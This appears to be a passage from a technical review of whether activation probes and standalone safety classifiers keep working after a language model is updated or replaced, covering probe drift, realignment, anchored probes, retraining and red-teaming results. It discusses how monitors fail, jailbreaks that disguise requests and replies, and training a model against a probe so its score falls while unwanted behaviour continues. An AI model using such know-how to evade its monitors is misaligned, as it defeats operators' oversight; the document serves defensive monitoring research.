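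The stated angle of 1° is wrong. If 1° were enough to ruin a probe, Tsatsos's probes could not have kept working at 35°. In the paper's formula, 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the smaller model's embeddings have 896 coordinates, so the length of the whole movement is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the tangent of the angle is about 0.60 and the angle is about 31°. It would be 1° only if 0.02 were the length of the whole movement.

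At 31°, the simulated drift is about as large as the drift from real distillation. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between a prompt's activations in the base model and in the distilled one, which correspond to angles of 16° to 38°. His probes kept working, but those tested under simulated drift failed, so the size of the drift can't explain the difference.

A better explanation is that Sahoo and colleagues drew separate noise for every comment, which scrambles the order of the scores, as in the example with four prompts. A real update applies the same new weights to every prompt, so much of the movement is likely to be shared. Shire and Kim found evidence for this when they tried to account for changes in false positive rates using only how far the average of the harmless scores had moved and how much their spread had changed. Their calculation matched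 the real change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 test cells, but in only 17 of the 22 cells where the rate had clearly moved.

Sahoo and colleagues report that AUC also fell to around 0.50 when they moved every embedding in the same fixed direction, v. This is puzzling because such a shift adds the same amount to every score, which shouldn't affect AUC. Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 should make little difference, since even the largest shift, 0.15, changes an embedding's length by only about 1%. They take the similar results across all kinds of drift as a sign of fundamental fragility, but a mistake in the experiment would also explain them.

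The paper cautions that drift from real updates may differ from the drift its formula produces. Its advice to retrain the classifier after every update may still be sensible, but the simulation is weak evidence for it.

### Why two tests on real updates disagree

Correcting the angle removes the conflict with the simulation, but Duan and Tsatsos got different results even though both used real updates. Their tests differed in several ways, as did Shire and Kim's, which applied frozen probes to official releases and post-training steps of models with up to 9 billion weights.

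| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update | Small fine-tunes of chat models | Distilled and chat successors of base models | New releases and post-training steps |
| Tokens | The last one, in chat format | Average of the last eight, in raw text | Average over the prompt or the user's message |
| Layers | Six fixed layers, all counted | The best layer on the old model | The best layer on the old model |
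| Prompts | WildGuardMix, XSTest and two other sets | XSTest and OR-Bench | Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix |
| Change in AUC | Median of −0.037 to −0.057 after fine-tuning | −0.015 to +0.053 | At most 0.006 either way |

The choice of prompts explains some of the disagreement. Duan's refusal-compliance task, the most stable of the four, uses XSTest and had a median loss of only 0.005. XSTest is the one dataset the two studies share, so their results are fairly close where they overlap. But results on XSTest aren't always stable. Shire and Kim cite work by Bakker and Louizos in which fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models to refuse lowered AUC on XSTest by 5.1 to 9.7 points, averaged over layers.

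The choice of layer may also matter. Duan gave equal weight to six fixed depths, including early layers that nobody would choose for a working probe. Tsatsos used only the layer that worked best on the base model. But when he ran a simpler kind of probe at every layer, the largest loss was 0.030, so his choice of layer can't explain the whole difference.

The choice of token could also explain why the results differ. In a chat-formatted prompt, the last token usually belongs to the template, not the user's text. Fine-tuning might well change that position more than it changes an average over several words, but none of the three studies tested this directly. Starting from base models may also have helped Tsatsos, because they became easier to classify as they turned into chat or reasoning models. Duan started from finished chat models.

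Shire and Kim's own small fine-tunes lowered probe AUC by a median of about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure for LoRA. They say they can't tell whether the model, the data, the task or the amount of training explains the difference. Until someone varies these one at a time, an operator can't predict from the type of update alone how much AUC a probe will lose.

### How a good AUC can hide a failure

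A threshold set for a low false positive rate depends on the few harmless prompts that score highest, which have little influence on AUC.

Duan's probes for harmful requests show the effect. Their median AUC fell by 0.024, while their median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 0.10. This is about what bell-shaped scores would produce. Let d be the gap between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

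AUC = Φ(d/√2)

recall at a 1% false positive rate = Φ(d − 2.33)

These probes started with an AUC of 0.946, which corresponds to a d of 2.27 and recall of about 48%. If AUC falls by 0.024, d drops to 2.00 and recall to about 37%. The high-stakes probes lost more recall, 11.7 percentage points, although their AUC fell by only 0.014. Individual results are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate depends on one or two of them.

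These recall figures assume a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on the updated model. An operator who keeps the old threshold may get a different rate. In 18 tests, Shire and Kim set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model and kept it after the update. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. Duan's criteria for a stale probe, which use only AUC, would not have classed the probe as stale in any of the 18 tests.

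When Mistral-7B changed from its base to its chat version, the probe's false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC fell by only 0.0058. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because harmful and harmless prompts both scored higher.

On the next release of the chat model, the probe failed in the opposite direction. Recall halved from 73.8% to 36.5% and false alarms almost disappeared, while AUC fell slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator would soon notice a flood of false alarms, but could mistake a drop in detections for a drop in attacks. Only one of the 18 tests failed this way, which is weak evidence about how common the problem is.

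Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine tests, most of which moved a probe from a base model to its chat version. Those tests also fed raw text to chat models, which may have contributed to the increases. In the other nine tests, the last steps of post-training for the OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 model families changed the false positive rate by less than a quarter. Tsatsos likewise found almost no movement in models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Late, light training may be fairly safe for a probe, though both results come from only a few models.

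The probe's confidence does not help find these failures. Whatever caused the drift, a logistic probe is confident about any prompt far from its boundary, including one that an update has pushed far to the wrong side. In Sahoo and colleagues' simulation, average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 when the classifier's accuracy had dropped to chance, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8.

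Fine-tuning a model to lower its score on a frozen probe can also hide a failure. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

Since the information usually survives an update, an operator may be able to translate the new activations back into the old model's terms. This is called label-free realignment. The operator runs the same prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that makes A·x_new as close as possible to x_old. The prompts need no labels, because the fit uses only the two sets of activations. The old probe then scores the translated activations:

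score = w·(A x_new) + b = (Aᵀw)·x_new + b

The second form shows that realignment is equivalent to replacing the probe's weights with Aᵀw. The old probe survives in the sense that the operator can calculate the new weights from it. To do this, the operator needs either access to the old model or saved activations from it, along with the prompts that produced them.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Duan counted a repair as successful if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, but the results were much better than this lenient test required. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and probes for harmful requests returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. AUC got much worse when Duan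 fitted the matrix to mismatched pairs of activations, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

But realignment doesn't reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix on three groups of nine updates. AUC stayed high throughout, but the false positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with an ordinary regularised fit, and in 13 with a matrix that could only rotate or reflect the activations.

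Resetting the probe's threshold was simpler and worked better for this purpose. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. In the nine tests where they tried this, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A new threshold can't restore the gap between harmful and harmless prompts if the update has narrowed it. For the Mistral probe with the 15% false positive rate, the new threshold gave a recall of 35%, below the original 40%.

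### Small open models and commercial systems

The models in these studies had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Researchers can't run such tests on a closed commercial model unless its developer helps.

Larger models make better probes possible. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained new probes on 20 open base models. In telling true statements from false ones, the best probe's error, measured as 1 − AUC, fell from 0.18 on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights to 0.056 on one with 72 billion. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest needed about 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best result, and the largest about 240. If that trend continues, retraining a probe will take fewer labels on a large model, and there will be less reason to keep the old one. But the study trained a new probe for every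 model, so its results don't show whether a frozen probe lasts longer on a large model than on a small one.

Commercial probes may also be more complex than the ones in these tests, nearly all of which were linear and used a single layer, but that wouldn't necessarily make them more stable. In Shire and Kim's tests, the false positive rate at least doubled in seven of nine cases for a small neural network probe and in eight of nine for a linear one.

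The updates themselves may also differ. A commercial update can combine new data, several stages of training and a new system prompt, and outsiders rarely know which of these changed. Shire and Kim state that they assume the model is replaced while the probe stays frozen, and they make no claim about any deployed system. Sahoo and colleagues say they could not determine how much drift occurs in production updates.

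## Can a probe be moved to a model with a different architecture?

A frozen probe can't run on a model whose activation lists have a different length, and on an unrelated model its scores are close to random even when the lengths match. An operator can instead describe both models' activations in shared terms, learn a translation from one model to the other, or train a new probe on the old labelled data. The first two methods keep some of the old probe's performance, but on current evidence they lose too much of it to replace retraining when the labels still exist.

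### Width, depth and coordinates

Qwen2.5-3B produces lists of 2,048 numbers and Llama-3.1-8B produces lists of 4,096, so a linear probe trained on the smaller model has no weights for half of the larger model's numbers.

A probe is also trained on one specific layer. If it reads layer 25 of 32 and the new model has 48 layers, the developer has to guess which layer does the same job. The usual guess is the layer at the same relative depth, here about layer 38, but the two layers may not correspond.

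A probe can also fail to transfer between models whose activations are the same size. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tests frozen probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The probes predicted either a model's answers to trivia questions or which answers were correct. Their AUC averaged 0.48 after the move, compared with 0.966 for probes used on the models they were trained on. The lowest AUC was 0.196, which means that probe ranked most pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order.

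The two developers trained their models separately, so the same position in the list represents different things in each. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the old weights, so a frozen probe often still ranks prompts well after an update.

### Shared reference examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid the mismatch by describing a piece of text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, which they call anchors. The method has five steps:

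1. Choose reference prompts from the labelled training data. The safety tests used 600.
2. Run them through the old model and save the activations at the last token of each prompt. Join the lists from all layers end to end into one vector, which for Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
3. Build the same kind of vector for the text to be checked, and measure its angle to every reference vector.
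4. Train an ordinary linear probe on the resulting list of 600 angles.
5. Run the same 600 prompts through the new model, compute angles there in the same way, and apply the old probe to them.

The angle between two vectors u and v is

s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The new model's list of angles always has 600 entries in the same order, whatever the model's width or depth. Step 5 needs no labels. Joining all the layers also means that nobody has to decide which layers correspond.

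A simple example with three reference prompts shows why this can work. Prompt A is harmful, prompts B and C are harmless, and x is a new request. The old model's vectors have two numbers and the new model's have three.

| | Old model | New model | Angle to x in both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | (1, 1) | (3, 3, 0) | – |
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) | 45° |
| B | (−1, 1) | (1, −1, −4) | 90° |
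| C | (−1, 0) | (−1, −2, −2) | 135° |

In radians, the angles are 0.79, 1.57 and 2.36. A probe with weights (−1, 0.5, 0.5) gives high scores to requests that lie near A and far from B and C. It scores x at −0.79 + 0.79 + 1.18 = 1.18 in both models, even though their vectors look very different. The scores match exactly because the new vectors are a rotated, enlarged copy of the old ones. In two real models, the angles match only roughly, and how well the probe works depends on how closely they match.

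The method needs more computation than an ordinary probe. Comparing one token of Llama-3.1-8B with 600 references takes about 79 million multiplications, 19,200 times as many as a linear probe on a single layer. That is only about 1% of the computation the model does for each token.

### Safety results on six models

The main safety test used six open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Each model replied to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, which contains real user conversations. Llama Guard 3, a standalone classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. The probes had to predict those labels from the activations, so the test measures agreement with Llama Guard 3, even where its labels are wrong.

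Recall in this table assumes a false positive rate of 10%.

| | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Anchored probe, moved (average) | Anchored probe, moved (best source) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails, AUC | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat, AUC | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| BeaverTails, recall | 86.0% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat, recall | 68.6% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 53.0% |

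To get the last column's results for each new model, the researchers tested the probe from each of the five other models on the remaining four, then moved the probe with the best average. An operator with labelled data for only one old model can't choose a probe this way and should expect a result closer to the average.

Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, a fair measure of what survived is the share of the AUC above 0.5:

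BeaverTails: (0.864 − 0.5) / (0.949 − 0.5) = 0.364 / 0.449 ≈ 81%

Toxic-chat: (0.836 − 0.5) / (0.875 − 0.5) = 0.336 / 0.375 ≈ 90%

According to the paper's summary, moved probes keep at least 85%. This is true of the average over the two datasets but not of BeaverTails alone. When the source is not chosen, the shares are 69% and 84%.

Recall fell more, with the share of unsafe replies that the probe missed on BeaverTails doubling from 18% to 36.5%. A 10% false positive rate is also far too high for most services. The recall figures depend on resetting the threshold for the new model, as in Duan's tests.

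The BeaverTails figures are rough because a test set of 200 replies contains only about 4 to 24 unsafe ones (2% to 12%, depending on the model). The standard error on the 0.864 figure is 0.046.

### Where moved probes fail

Bakker and Louizos then tried three models outside the original six. For each new model, they compared the moved probe with an anchored probe trained on that model.

| New model | BeaverTails: trained there / moved | Toxic-chat: trained there / moved |
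| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.951 / 0.792 | 0.896 / 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 / 0.630 | 0.869 / 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 / 0.575 | 0.731 / 0.669 |

The Toxic-chat results are more informative than the BeaverTails results, because the three models gave so few unsafe replies to BeaverTails prompts that one of the OLMo test sets contained none. On Toxic-chat, the moved probe did nearly as well as the new one on OLMo but much worse on Gemma.

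A probe can also fail when the new model clearly has the information. In a separate test, probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether a model would get a maths problem right. On GPT-OSS, the moved probe had an AUC of 0.524, close to guessing, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. The researchers suggest this may have contributed, but they can't separate its effect from that of other differences. Trivia probes moved to the same model without trouble.

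Moving a probe to a larger model seems easier than moving it to a smaller one. On general-knowledge questions, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one scored 0.505. The first result is encouraging for upgrades, but picking out a correct answer is a different task from spotting misuse, and nobody has shown the same result for a safety probe.

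Performance fell further when the data changed along with the model. A probe trained on BeaverTails reached only 0.651 on another model's Toxic-chat replies, even with the best source model. Live traffic rarely looks like training data, so an operator may see performance closer to this than to the main results.

More complex probes moved less well than linear ones. A small neural network probe averaged 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat after a move. Rescaling the angles to suit the new model raised these scores to 0.765 and 0.780, and the rescaling needs no labels. Probes that learn which tokens to attend to did worse than simple averaging on anchored activations, but not on ordinary ones. These results are relevant to Google's Gemini probes, which include both a small neural network and an attention step.

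Bakker and Louizos also looked for a way to predict without labels whether a move would succeed. They measured how closely two models agreed on the angles among the reference prompts, but this agreement correlated only weakly (0.146) with the moved probe's AUC. An operator can therefore move the probe without labels but needs labelled examples to find out whether it works.

### Learned maps between two models

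The second method is to translate the new model's activations into the old model's terms, as in label-free realignment after an update. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, do this with a matrix P and a constant vector c, so that

x_old ≈ P x_new + c

Here P can be rectangular, so it can map a list to one of a different length. The researchers fit a second map in the other direction at the same time, with a penalty if applying one map and then the other doesn't return the original list.

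Chen and colleagues tested probes on two Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million weights. On average across eight yes-or-no classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller model were about as accurate on the larger model as probes trained on the larger model itself. But both models come from one family, were trained on the same data and are tiny by current standards, so this is close to the easiest case for moving a probe.

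Mapping one layer to another with a single matrix still requires choosing which layers to pair. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that builds the activations of each old-model layer from a mix of all the new model's layers, with weights that depend on the input. A second part of the network, shared across layers, converts the mix to the old model's width. They trained it on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

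Their probing test used probes that detect hallucinations, meaning made-up answers, on trivia questions.

| Move | Same relative depth, AUC | Many-to-many map, AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between models of similar size | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Probe from a smaller model, used on a larger one | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Probe from a larger model, used on a smaller one | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The middle row is the closest to a typical upgrade, and there the more flexible map gained only 0.004, less than the variation between training runs. All of these AUCs are low, but the probes may have been weak before the move because hallucinations are hard to detect. A misuse probe might do better. There is little evidence that a learned map can move a misuse probe between model families.

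To use a learned map, the operator must also have activations from both models on the same text, and must fit a new map for every pair of models. Moving an anchored probe requires only its own weights and the reference prompts, so the operator can do it even when the old model is no longer available.

### Retraining from the old labelled data

The third method is to discard the trained probe and train a new one on the new model by the same procedure. Kramár and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their account gives a fair idea of how much work a new probe takes.

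The largest reusable part is the training data. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts and harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The training set had 3,175 prompts, of which 1,928 were short attacks. Running that many short prompts through a new model takes very little computation. The labels also stay valid, because they describe what a user asked for and the Gemini probes read only the user's input. A probe that reads replies is harder to rebuild, because the new model writes different replies, which a person or classifier has to label.

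The test data was much larger, with more than 50,000 prompts, and part of it depended on the original model's replies. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid attacks inside stories, and an automated grader checked that the replies were harmful. A developer would have to repeat that check for a new model, which may not give harmful replies to the same prompts.

For each probe design, the team trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set. Picking the best copy typically lowered the weighted test error by only 0.3 percentage points, while moving from a simple linear probe to the best design lowered it from 6.4% to under 3%. A developer short on time could therefore train fewer copies with little increase in error.

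Long inputs were the main expense in training the probe. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the activations for a full set of prompts that long don't fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe. Training on long prompts therefore cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. But older probe designs trained only on short prompts missed most attacks buried in long ones. A linear probe missed 99% of them, and a standard attention probe missed 88%.

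The team solved most of this with a better design. Its chosen probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps only the highest result, so a long stretch of harmless code can't dilute one harmful request. The team trained this probe only on short prompts, and it missed 3% of the long attacks. Its overall weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for an attention probe trained on long prompts. If the design works as well on the next model, the developer will again avoid most of the 22-fold cost.

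Some evidence suggests that the designs carry over. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues retrained them on Gemma-2 9B, an open-weight base model, using public datasets on subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news. The best designs again beat a simple linear method, by about 0.03 in AUC, but the ranking changed. The standard attention probe, which had failed on Gemini's long inputs, was among the best on Gemma, where training and test prompts were alike.

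The appendix also reports that the team's own linear probe had a median AUC of only 0.814 on Gemma, while a linear method from earlier research reached 0.944 on the same data. The team attributes the gap to training settings that it had tuned for much larger probes. So a developer can reuse the settings with the same probe design, but should retune them for a different one. None of these tests concerned misuse, and the team never moved a trained probe from one model to another.

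### Developers and outside auditors

| Method | Needed from the old model | Needed from the new model | Labels for the new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference examples | The probe and the reference prompts | Activations | Only to check the result |
| Learned map | The probe, and activations on shared text | Activations | Only to check the result |
| Retraining | Nothing | Activations | Old labels for prompts, new ones for replies |

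A developer with full access should normally retrain the probe on the new model. It has the labelled prompts and can read the new model's activations before release, so the other methods save little work and have lower recall. An anchored probe could serve as a stopgap, for instance if the developer has deleted the labelled conversations for privacy reasons. A learned map suits the rarer case in which the labels are gone but the old model is still available.

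An outside auditor's choice depends on what access the developer allows. None of the three methods works if the auditor can see only text. If the auditor can run its own labelled prompts through the model and read the activations, it should also train a new probe. Wu and Wei's tests suggest that this may not take many labels on a large model.

Reference examples are most useful when a developer will run an auditor's software on its own machines but won't release activations or customer conversations. The auditor could train an anchored probe on open-weight models and send it to the developer with the reference prompts. Bakker and Louizos propose a similar arrangement for private data. The auditor should include some labelled test prompts, because otherwise neither side could tell whether the model was rarely misused or the probe had stopped working. The auditor should also ask whether the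 developer has used the probe's scores in training, because such training can hide a failure.

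## Can a standalone classifier guard the next model unchanged?

A standalone classifier can run in front of a new model without changes because it reads text and doesn't use the model's activations. The evidence that it protects the new model equally well is encouraging but thin, since almost no published tests compare how the same classifier performs with two different models. Developers often rebuild their classifiers anyway to cut costs, block newly discovered attacks or stop blocking harmless requests.

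### From a written list to a threshold

The developer first lists what the classifier should block and allow. Anthropic published such a list for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. In this list, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
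| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The developer then needs labelled examples of each category. For its classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic generates artificial examples from the written rules. For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company collected conversations that broke its rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from automated red-teaming programs over several rounds. Anthropic gave extra weight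 to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because it expects those to enable widespread abuse.

Next, the developer fine-tunes a language model on the examples to give each conversation a harm score. This model is usually smaller than the one it guards. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, to guard the much larger Claude Opus 4.

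The last step is to set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues chose one that would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold would go just below the hundredth-highest score. The developer can use the same collection to set a threshold for any later classifier.

### What the classifier needs from the model it guards

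A standalone classifier splits text into tokens and computes activations on its own, so unlike a frozen probe, it doesn't depend on the guarded model's size or design. An operator can put its own classifier in front of a closed model that it accesses only through a vendor's API.

The same is true of Anthropic's newer design, the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes it.

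The written list can also depend on what models can do. For example, Anthropic wants to block people from using Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, fewer flaws meet that description. A classifier could therefore be enforcing an outdated rule even if neither it nor the model it guards had changed.

A more capable model may also need a lower threshold. Suppose that the classifier's score p is an accurate estimate of the chance that a request is harmful. Let H be the cost of letting a harmful request through and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when the expected cost of answering is higher than the expected cost of blocking:

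p·H > (1 − p)·C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should block every request the classifier scores above 1%. If the next model could do ten times as much damage with the same request, the threshold should drop to about 0.1%. The old threshold would then be too lenient, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

Anthropic describes its adjustments in terms of a "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

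### The January 2026 red-teaming comparison

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Mrinank Sharma introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a system that used one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. Cunningham and colleagues recount that it held up well against universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get harmful answers to most questions in a field. But it increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it hard to deploy. Sharma's team concluded that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on that of the classifiers. If that is right, a developer can replace the guarded model without losing much protection.

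In a January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared this older design with an exchange classifier. Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. They later ran a similar test on a cascade of a small exchange classifier and a larger one.

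| Safeguard | Guarded model | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the older design. Four of the older system's 13 failures were strategies that worked on all eight questions, and red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Only one such strategy worked against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

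The two systems guarded different models, however. The researchers say in a footnote that this shouldn't affect the comparison much, citing the 2025 finding that robustness comes mainly from the classifiers. Their own data can't confirm this, because the older design guarded only Sonnet 3.7 and both exchange designs guarded only Opus 4. The difference in failure rates could therefore come from the guarded model or the type of classifier. The cascade used newly trained classifiers, yet its failure rate on Opus 4 was almost the same as the single classifier's. This would be expected if all exchange classifiers were about equally good, but also if Opus 4 were harder to misuse than Sonnet 3.7.

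The counts are also too small to support firm conclusions. If the first two systems had the same true failure rate, two or fewer of their 15 failures would still fall in the smaller test about a quarter of the time. The two Opus 4 tests together had 7 failures in 795,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for Sonnet 3.7. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 8% of the time. Both calculations assume that failures are independent and that every query was an equally serious attempt, but the researchers had changed the questions and the payments by the time they tested the cascade.

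The guarded model may also matter. To get past a classifier, attackers often have to disguise their requests and have the model disguise its replies, which makes it harder for the model to answer well. Cunningham and colleagues found that Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, 49% with one form of disguise and 32.3% with another. A successor that handles disguised text better could give more useful answers to the same attack, even if the classifier missed as many attacks as before.

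Researchers could test how much the guarded model matters with a fairly simple experiment. They would put the same trained classifier, with the same threshold, in front of both Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and have the same red-teamers attack both. Until someone publishes such a test, the claim that the guarded model hardly matters is plausible but unproven.

### One classifier in front of two models

Anthropic came close to running that experiment in June 2026. It and Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming competitions, paid people to attack Fable 5 in a private contest and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a public one. According to Anthropic, both models had the same cyber classifier. Each also had an activation probe, and Anthropic had to train the one for Opus 4.8 separately, though on the same data.

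This is direct evidence that the trained classifier, not just the method used to train it, can move between models. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier works equally well on both. By 5 June, the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Two succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The private contest had received 2,000 attempts, none successful. But at the public contest's success rate, 2,000 attempts would produce only 0.04 successes on average, so the private contest would probably have had none even if attempts were several times more likely to succeed on Fable 5.

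The contests also tested the safeguards less severely than a real attack might. Participants couldn't use the programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

A separate internal test gives some support to the view that safeguards matter more than the model they guard. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training and had it try to get other models to complete short cyber tasks. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but on only 5% against Fable 5. Fable 5's underlying model is far better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, so lack of ability can't explain the drop. Refusal training probably doesn't explain it either, because the underlying model and Opus 4.8 gave harmless replies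 at similar rates (97.09% and 97.46%) on Anthropic's general test of harmful requests. Fable 5's stronger external checks are the most likely cause, though the test can't separate the classifier's contribution from the probe's.

### Why developers rebuild classifiers anyway

A standalone classifier is itself a language model, so it becomes outdated as other language models do. Cunningham and colleagues built their first exchange classifier on Claude Haiku 3.5. For the cascade, they built the larger classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5, even though the model it guarded was still Opus 4.

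The main reason was cost. The first exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. Switching to the newer Haiku model cut the cost to a third, and the complete cascade cut it by a factor of 5.4. In the cascade, the small first classifier costs about a third as much per conversation as the second and passes about 10% of traffic to it. If the first costs 1 unit per conversation, the second adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 units on average. The first therefore accounts for 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the total, which matches the reported share.

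Rebuilding a classifier has the same consequences as any other model swap. The researchers could reuse their training procedure, and they again used WildChat to set the larger classifier's threshold. But they had to train new weights, and the old red-teaming results no longer applied to the system. They needed another 569,000 queries to show that the new classifiers were about as robust as the old one. Even that test was incomplete, because participants in the paid programme found no strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, while expert red-teamers outside it found one with a lot of effort and automated tools.

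Another reason to rebuild is that a classifier may do badly on requests unlike those in its training data. The best public evidence comes from open guard models, standalone classifiers that anyone can download and place in front of a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them, including models from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks.

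Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did only 6.5 percentage points worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Young suspects that some guard models had seen the public prompts during training, which would have inflated their scores on public tests.

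These gaps partly reflect the mix of prompts. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that let everything through would score at least 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, without having memorised anything. But the mix can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop. It caught at least 83% of the harmful public prompts, even assuming it judged every harmless one correctly, but at most about 36% of the harmful new ones.

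The Llama Guard models did worse because they caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful prompts, although they correctly allowed 97% to 99% of harmless ones. An operator that chose one for its low rate of false alarms would get very little protection. Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of judging it. One of them was Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the model with the smallest drop on new prompts. An operator that uses a fine-tuned language model as a classifier should therefore discard any output that isn't a verdict.

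Young's tests didn't include a guarded model, so they don't measure the effect of a model swap. They show that a classifier can fail when attackers change their wording, which can happen at any time. An operator would still have to test its classifier on new prompts even if it never replaced its main model.

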